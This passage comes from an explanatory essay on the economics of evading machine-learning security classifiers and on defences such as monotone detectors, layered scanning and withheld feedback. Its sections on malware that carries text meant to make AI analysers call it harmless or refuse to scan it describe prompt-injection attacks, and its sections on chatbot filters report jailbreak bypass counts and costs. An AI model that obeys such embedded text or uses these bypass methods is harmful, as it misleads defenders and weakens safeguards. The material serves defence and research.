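Sophos reached a similar result from a year of customer cases ending in June 2026. Its *Fake AI, real malware* counts 38 cases with genuine AI involvement, and in 35 of them the attackers were exploiting AI products or brands, for example with fake installers. The clearest case of AI-written malware was a remote-control program that a person had built with a coding agent. It first infected a computer that Sophos wasn't monitoring, so the attacker got in without having to evade Sophos's classifiers. When the program reached a monitored computer, Sophos's product flagged it.

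### What companies can see and what they sell

Companies that run AI models see attackers at an earlier stage, when they ask for help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 84.4% had sought help with evading defences and 64.7% with making files or information harder to analyse. These categories include much more than fooling classifiers, and the researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail. The figures show strong demand, but they don't measure how often the resulting tools worked.

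Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws partly on data from Google's Gemini models, describes attackers' use of AI as reaching an "industrial scale". This is compatible with Unit 42's finding that few of its samples reached customers, because attackers can make thousands of requests and produce thousands of files without using most of them against a defended target.

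The vendors' conclusions also suit their businesses. Unit 42 concludes that existing products stop AI-written malware, and its parent company sells such products. Arctic Wolf emphasises what signatures miss and promotes a product that doesn't depend on them. These interests may influence which counts the vendors publish, though they don't make the counts false. Sophos, for example, doesn't say how many of the lab's nearly 80 modules got past its own product, although that number would be more informative than the total.

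These reports can also miss attacks that nobody noticed. Unit 42 partly avoids this problem by searching both alerts and records of files on customers' computers. But it could search only for files that someone had already identified, so it would miss any evasion that nobody has discovered.

### Deceiving the AI that reads malware

Defenders also use AI, which gives attackers a new target. Some security systems extract the text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does or whether it is malicious. Because the model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, it may follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction.

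*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports on 84 malware samples from four families that contained text meant to influence AI models analysing them. Cisco Talos collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026. In the earliest, a comment told AI systems that the program was harmless and didn't need analysis. At least four other attackers copied the comment word for word into nine more scripts. Copying it takes almost no effort and can't break the program, because the comment has no effect when the program runs. Attackers also don't need to know the model's parameters, see its scores or send it test queries.

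The best of these techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure is weak evidence of how often the 84 samples succeeded against real defences, because it covers only the strongest techniques under test conditions. The text has to be readable for the model to respond to it, so Fetterman considers the technique always detectable. But a defender has to look for it in whatever wording or language the attacker chooses, without flagging innocent files such as security research that discusses the same trick.

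Such text makes a file more suspicious to anyone who reads it, because a normal program has little reason to include a comment reassuring an AI analyst. The trick helps the attacker only if the model's verdict keeps a person or another detector from examining the file.

In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described an attempt to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse a malicious script, rather than persuade it that the script was safe. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used the script in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group put a decoy request for dangerous information in a comment, apparently hoping that a scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. Whether this works depends on what the wider system does after a refusal, since a defender can escalate any file that the model refuses to analyse.

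ESET doesn't report that the trick fooled a scanner, so the case is evidence only of the attackers' intent. But the attack was targeted, and intruders with a particular victim have the most reason to put work into evasion, yet this group also tried a method that took almost no effort. Adding a language model to a defence can therefore give attackers an easy option they didn't have before, even if the model catches malware that older classifiers miss.

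### Measurements that would show a real fall in cost

Counts of AI-written files can't show whether evasion now takes less time or money. A better test would be to give attackers of similar skill the same task, let only some of them use AI, and record their working hours and computing costs. An attempt would count as a success only if the file got past a complete, current security product and still performed its malicious function.

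*BypassGym* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can produce a program that runs a supplied malicious payload on a Windows computer with a deployed security product. It notes that earlier evaluations gave only limited insight into this ability, and that agents may lack specialised knowledge of evasion. Researchers can use such a benchmark to measure how often an agent succeeds, and can repeat it with each new model. To estimate an attacker's costs, they would also need to count the human work involved.

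They would also need to know how long each evasion lasts. If AI also lets defenders write signatures faster, attackers might spend less on each evasion but need many more of them.

The prices criminals charge for disguising files would provide evidence from outside the laboratory. If the price fell from $20 to $2 per file and the files evaded detection just as often and for just as long, the cost of evasion would have dropped. A steady price would be harder to interpret, because the extra work of evading better defences could offset any labour saved.

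A provider could find out whether cheaper evasion had become common by thoroughly examining a random sample of the files its system had passed. In the earlier example of a billion files a day, a classifier that missed 40,000 malicious ones would pass about one for every 25,000 files, so a sample of a million passed files would contain about 40. If a later sample of the same size contained 80, more malware would probably be getting through, although the provider would still have to find out whether AI was the reason. Such a study would be expensive, but unlike a count of alerts, it would include attacks nobody had noticed.

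## What follows for the design of defences

Defenders have to choose their defences before anyone has measured well what evasion costs or how common it is. Nasr and colleagues accept that researchers have not found a way to remove every evasion of a neural network, and propose the modest aim of raising the attacker's costs until the model is no longer the weakest part of the system. In economic terms, the cheapest remaining evasion should cost an attacker more than it earns.

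### Making evasion unprofitable

Defenders can make an evasion unprofitable without making it harder to find. The spammer in the earlier calculation needed 15 campaigns to recover the $6,000 cost of an evasion. If the provider blocks the evasion after five campaigns, the spammer has earned $2,000, for a net loss of $4,000.

Fast blocking does little against an intruder, who needs the evasion to work only once. In the same calculation, the evasion cost $6,000 and was worth $80,000 to an intruder with a $1 million target. To make it unprofitable, the defender would have to raise its cost above $80,000, or add other obstacles until the evasion raised the intruder's chance of success from 2% to less than 2.6%, a gain worth less than $6,000.

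Making one trick harder also achieves little if attackers can easily use another. In the phishing study by Allagan and colleagues, a couple of easy changes were enough to get the typical page past even the most accurate model.

One objection is that a state intelligence service may gladly spend far more than $80,000 on one target. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), partly answers this in its discussion of AI misuse. It accepts that safeguards on the most capable models will not prevent all misuse, because building a model with the same abilities becomes cheaper every year. But strong safeguards delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare.

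A malware detector can similarly delay an intruder. While the intruder works on an evasion, the target can install updates, and each test against a connected product may alert its maker. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a delay helps only defenders who use it, and a well-funded attacker may prepare without being noticed. An organisation facing such attackers should not rely mainly on a classifier. It can also use defences that do not depend on recognising malware, such as a list of approved programs and strict access controls.

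### Features the attack depends on

Evasion takes more effort if the classifier relies on features that an attacker can't change without breaking the attack. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, looked for such features in malicious PDF files. They used an automated tool that deletes, inserts and swaps parts of a file, then opens the result in a sealed test environment to check that it is still malicious. Some features hardly ever changed in the files that still worked. Tong and colleagues call these conserved features, and think the features probably reflect parts of the file that the attack needs.

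The researchers then hardened several PDF detectors by repeatedly attacking each one, adding the successful evasions to its training data with the correct label, and retraining it. After ten rounds with real altered files, the detectors resisted the tool. The researchers also tried a shortcut, altering only lists of feature values, but this left two of the detectors vulnerable. When they barred the simulated attacker from changing conserved features, the shortcut worked almost as well as using real files.

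A second attack method evaded the detectors trained on real altered files, but not those trained with the conserved features held fixed. The first group had probably learned to recognise the changes that one tool typically makes. Conserved features have a similar weakness, however, because the researchers identified them by observing which features one tool left unchanged. A malware author who rewrites the program might be able to change them.

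A much simpler defence also worked on a copy of PDFrate, the PDF detector that Šrndić and Laskov had evaded. Tong and colleagues replaced its numerical features with yes/no ones, and the attack tool could no longer evade it. This probably helped because adding more of something the file already contains can raise a count but doesn't change a yes/no feature.

### Classifiers that added content cannot fool

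Many evasions add harmless content, because removing something may break the program. In a monotone classifier, adding a feature can never lower the malicious score. In the earlier spam example, two innocent words lowered a message's score from 7 to the threshold of 5. A monotone filter doesn't subtract points for innocent words, so the message would still score 7 even if the spammer added a thousand of them.

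Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that an attacker cannot evade a detector that meets two conditions:

1. None of the changes available to the attacker lowers any feature.
2. Raising a feature never lowers the score.

If the detector flags a program, it also flags any version the attacker can make from it, however much the attacker adds. Each such version has feature values at least as high as the original's, and therefore a score at least as high.

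Engineers can easily overlook the first condition. Many detectors record what share of a file each byte value makes up, and adding text lowers the shares of bytes that the text doesn't contain. With a standard set of features that includes such shares, a monotone neural network resisted attacks on only 71.5% of malicious programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code would find hard to lower, and with these the monotone network resisted every attack.

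Sometimes a defender can repair a feature that fails the condition. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count for the first falls and the count for the second rises. Their sum stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use it. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector with such a guarantee can be rewritten as a monotone one on suitably transformed features. The proof does not give a practical way to find an accurate detector.

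The monotone network's guarantee came with a large loss in classification performance. Its AUC, on which 50% is no better than guessing, was 69.0% on the 40 features, against 89.9% for the ordinary network. A random forest that was not monotone reached 94.6% on the same features and still resisted 98.5% of attacks. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest as a compromise. Its results suggest that choosing features carefully can provide much of the protection by itself.

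Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared ordinary and monotone detectors on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The simulated attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. With full knowledge of the model, these attackers evaded all but one of the ordinary detectors at least 95% of the time, but never evaded a monotone detector.

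The table gives each detector's F1 score when nobody attacked. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
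| Herzog and colleagues' network | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

Even the ordinary versions scored poorly, partly because apps changed so much after the training year. The new network lost less performance than the others. It takes the text of each feature as input, so it can use features that did not exist when it was trained, and it keeps the strongest evidence of malice instead of adding up all the evidence.

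Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid because no feature can lower an app's score in a monotone detector. If a legitimate banking app has every feature of some malicious app and a few more, it must score at least as high. The detector then has to flag both or miss the malicious one.

The guarantee also covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues left out attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, and describe removal as an open problem. Monotone detectors are therefore most useful when attackers have only a finished program and can't easily rewrite it.

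### Power use as a sign of hidden training

Features measured from a physical process can be harder to fake than anything in a file. Some proposals for regulating AI would require developers to report large training runs, so a regulator would need to know whether a data centre's chips were training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier built to detect this. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and has no access to the model or its data.

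Training a model on a batch of data takes about three times as much computation as running it on the same batch, because the chip also has to compute how to adjust the model. A developer hiding the training can slow it down or mix it with other work, but can't skip this step. This limits how much training they can hide and how quickly they can do it, though some hidden training may still go undetected.

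Across all its workloads, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 3.06%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless jobs would cause about 300 false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari also played attacker and defender over five rounds, inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. The retrained classifier always caught disguises it had seen. In the last round, the attacker could inspect the previous classifier and escaped it up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of these new disguises, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the kinds it had not seen.

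It did much better on training runs spread over several chips, as large models require, and caught at least 99.6% of such runs even when the disguise was new. Reading the sensors costs almost nothing, but the owner of the chips must not be able to forge the readings. Preventing forgery would take tamper-resistant hardware and a secure way to send the data, which would add to the cost of the classifier itself.

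### Guarantees and retraining

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's verdict. For images, the set usually consists of small changes. Gimenez and colleagues consider such a set unsuitable for malware, because malware writers don't need to keep their changes small.

The changes a defence is designed to withstand have to match those attackers can make to real objects. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotone classifiers with neural networks trained to withstand specified insertions and deletions in a PDF. The monotone classifiers had stronger guarantees against insertion, but the networks with guarantees against both insertion and deletion held up better against attackers who could do either.

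Adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples, doesn't prove that the model is robust, but it often reduces accuracy less than defences that do. In the experiments by Gimenez and colleagues, it raised resistance to about 95% with no loss of AUC. This looks much better than the result for Gmail's file-type model, which lost accuracy and failed once attackers made more changes than were used in training. However, the attacks on Windows malware had only 60 seconds each, and an attacker with more time might have done better.

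Retraining on attacks seen in use is a slower form of the same defence. In a simulation by Herzog and colleagues, attackers altered every malicious app while analysts labelled 400 apps a month for retraining. The share of detected malware that attackers could get past the ordinary version of the researchers' network fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, but attackers still evaded the older linear model every time.

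Attackers can also try to keep their apps out of the retraining data. In a second version of the test, they kept altering an app until the detector misclassified it with enough confidence that it was not sent to an analyst. The ordinary network's F1 score fell from 36.7, when attackers stopped at the first success, to 30.3. The monotone version scored 38.4 in both tests. Without attackers the ordinary network was clearly better, so the choice between them depends on how much of the malware a provider expects people to disguise by adding code.

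Retraining faster would shorten the time an evasion keeps working, but somebody has to label the new examples correctly. An attacker can exploit haste by sending misleading examples, and a monotone classifier does not protect against this kind of poisoning.

### Withholding feedback and keeping a secret

Providers can make a search harder by hiding scores, delaying verdicts and penalising accounts that submit many malicious inputs. The case for hiding scores and delaying verdicts relies more on arithmetic than on measurements from live services. For example, one attack described earlier needed 311 queries to evade a commercial image filter. If the attacker had to wait an hour for each answer before choosing the next query, the search would take about 13 days.

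Such a delay would be acceptable for reviewing a new advertiser but not for delivering email. An email provider can instead deliver a doubtful message and remove it later, but the recipient may open it first. Hiding scores is less disruptive, although customers may need some explanation to get a harmless file unblocked.

Account penalties can hurt heavy users. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who uploads 10,000 harmless photos can expect ten flags, enough to lose an account under a rule that allows seven. A provider can reduce this risk by considering the share of a user's uploads that it flags, or by having a person review the account first. But an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless uploads. Stateful detection, which looks for related queries, can help expose this.

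If a classifier depends on a secret that the provider can replace, replacing it makes what an attacker has already learned less useful. If Gmail's secret scrambling key leaked, for example, Google could choose another and retrain the model, and evasions fitted to the old key would often stop working. None of these measures helps if the attacker has a current copy of the whole classifier, including its secrets.

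### What layers add

Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of malicious files, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the first misses 100, the second misses ten of those, and the third misses one of those ten, so together they miss 0.1%.

Detectors that learn from similar data tend to make similar errors. If 5% of malicious files exploit a weakness that all three detectors share, the system will miss at least 5% of malicious files, about 50 times as many as if the detectors' errors were independent. False alarms also add up. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files and any one of them can block a file, the system may block up to 0.3% of benign files.

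An attacker who can test against all three detectors can keep trying new versions of a file until one passes. If each version has a 0.1% chance of passing, this takes about 1,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 at $1 per attempt.

An attacker who learns which detector blocked each version can defeat the first detector in about ten attempts, keep that change, and then work on the second and third. If the changes don't interfere with one another, the search takes about 30 attempts instead of 1,000. Providers therefore have good reason not to reveal which detector blocked an input.

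To save money, many systems run a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the first flags. If each independently misses 10% of attacks and the system blocks only what both flag, it catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attacks, which is worse than either classifier alone. The first stage must therefore flag generously enough to miss very little.

The system should also send a file to the next stage when analysis fails. A scanner may time out, fail to recognise a format, or use a language model that refuses to read the file. If the system treats any of these failures as a pass, an attacker only has to make the analysis fail, which may be easier than making malware look harmless. The next stage should usually be automated, because a provider that scans a billion files a day would have 100,000 failures a day even at a failure rate of 0.01%. Attackers could also flood the queue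 for the next stage, so the system needs a rule for handling files when that queue is full.

### Filters on AI chatbots

Companies that offer AI chatbots use classifiers to block requests for help with weapons or hacking. They are in an unusually strong position because the model runs on their servers and they see every request and answer. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a given area.

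Layered defences have let fewer attacks through. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), about 14% of a sample of attacks succeeded against a safety-trained model without filters. Filtering requests lowered this to 2%, and adding a filter on answers lowered it to 0.5%. But an attacker who finds one of the few prompts that work can reuse it, so the average success rate across attempts understates the risk.

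*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved this defence. The new version judges each answer together with the request. Its first stage, called a probe, needs very little extra compute because it reuses numbers that the chatbot already computes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The two stages made less similar errors than two ordinary classifiers did, which is desirable in a layered defence.

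Anthropic offered people rewards for bypassing four versions of the system. A bypass counts as serious in the table if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
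| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing cost is impressive. The refusal rate also fell, from 0.38% in the first published version to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The lower figure comes from a month in which the system assessed real traffic without blocking it.

The evidence that the last version is also the hardest to bypass is weaker, because the counts of serious bypasses are so small. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage version, there would still be about a 50% chance that testers would find at most one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version and found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours. None found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail. None had found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside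 the reward programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed ten minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The improvement was uneven, and it was often much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful request. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that an AISI team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

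A safeguard at one company also does little if a competitor's model is as capable and easier to break. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reported testing four leading models with combinations of publicly known techniques. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of searching.

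The $14,200 is the cost of one basic method, not the minimum cost of evasion. At $500 a day per person, six hours of work by a team of five would cost less than $2,500. AISI may have tested a different model and made different requests, but the comparison shows how much a cost estimate can depend on the attacker's skill.

As with malware, a bypass can make the result less useful to the attacker. Two bypasses that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on a difficult science test from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. The researchers still worry that attackers could find bypasses that do less damage.

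These testers had permission to keep trying. A provider can close the account of an ordinary user who makes thousands of suspicious requests, so the same search would probably be harder for a criminal. The provider loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run the model privately and switch the filters off.

### Whether to publish security models

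Publishing a security model gives attackers a copy they can search privately for weaknesses, as happened with Gmail's file-type model. It also lets outsiders find weaknesses before criminals do. Nasr and colleagues consider both effects and think their case shows the value of openness, because the public model led to an attack they disclosed and a defence Google deployed. They released the defence code but not the attack code, which universities can request.

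Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier and invited others to defeat it. This is risky, because in their own tests, attackers who could inspect a previous version did far better than those who could not. But the tests also showed that the defender can recover quickly by retraining if someone reports the new disguise.

The case for secrecy depends on where the model runs. If it is part of a product on users' computers, skilled attackers can extract it anyway, so secrecy mainly hinders honest researchers. If it is kept secret and runs only on a company's servers, attackers must either build a substitute or send queries the company can see. Publishing also does less harm when the company can quickly update every copy. A company that publishes a chatbot's weights can't update the copies other people have downloaded.

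A company can compromise by publishing the design and a separately trained model while keeping the production model and its key secret. Outsiders will then study a different model and may miss some of the production model's flaws. The company can reduce this problem by letting a few trusted researchers test the real system, as Gmail did.

### How to test a defence

A useful test covers the whole system, because a rule, another scanner or an analyst may still stop an attacker who fools one model. Testers should also know how the defence works and have time to adapt. The two-stage chatbot filter resisted people working for rewards but later failed against experts with better tools.

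Detectors need to be compared at the same false-positive rate, one that customers would tolerate. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no provider would use. A detector with an AUC of 94.6% might therefore catch very little malware when limited to one false alarm per 1,000 benign files. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting each classifier they compared to refuse 0.1% of the same collection of ordinary conversations.

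Testers should also be careful with perfect scores. If none of 200 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and an attacker who can try thousands of times needs only one success. A proof such as the one for monotone detectors avoids this uncertainty, but only for the changes it covers.

The results should include the attacker's working hours and skill as well as queries and computing, and how long the evasion lasted before the defender noticed it. Suppose two experts, each paid $500 a day, work for 15 days and use $1,000 of computing in total, so the evasion costs $16,000. If the defender blocks it six days after its first use, a spammer who runs one $400 campaign a day would earn $2,400 from it and lose $13,600, while the intruder with the $1 million target would still gain $64,000.
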